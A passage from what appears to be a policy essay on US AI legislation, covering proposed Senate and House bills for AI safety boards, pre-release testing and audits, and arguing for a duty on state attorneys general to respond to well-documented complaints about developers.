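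Several bills in Congress would add devices that the state laws lack. On September 24, 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills, writing for a small AI news site, reported penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for one violation lasting a year, which is enough to matter even to a frontier developer. An earlier bill on Warner's website, U.S. Senate (2026), would have set up an AI Risk Board and enabled testing before release. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

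The House's main proposal is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require large developers to register and undergo annual audits, and would create an emergency power. It would also override state law in three areas, so developers could be audited but face fewer enforcers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on July 23. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027.

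### The case for discretion

Suppose an office can investigate ten complaints a year and receives 200, of which five are serious. If the law makes it take complaints in the order they arrive, it will reach a serious one about once every four years. An office free to choose could investigate all five every year and have time for five others. Competitors could make the problem worse by filing complaints against one another.

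The other objection is that rigid penalties punish honest mistakes, as California's mandatory fines for wastewater violations did. The fines also applied to late monitoring reports, so sites that had discharged nothing could owe large penalties for failing to report that. Legislators later softened the rule. California's attorney general can overlook a developer's honest misreading of its own safety framework, but could not do so under a duty to sue over every breach.

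Mandatory penalties could also lead developers to make their frameworks vaguer, much as technology companies cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code just before audits began.

These objections are much weaker against a duty to respond to complaints than against a duty to sue. A legislature could make penalties automatic only for breaches that anyone can verify, such as a missing safety report. For any other well-documented complaint, it could give the attorney general six months to publish a reasoned response, with the option to ask for more time if publicity would harm an investigation. Under such a rule, Bonta would have had to respond to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by August 2026.
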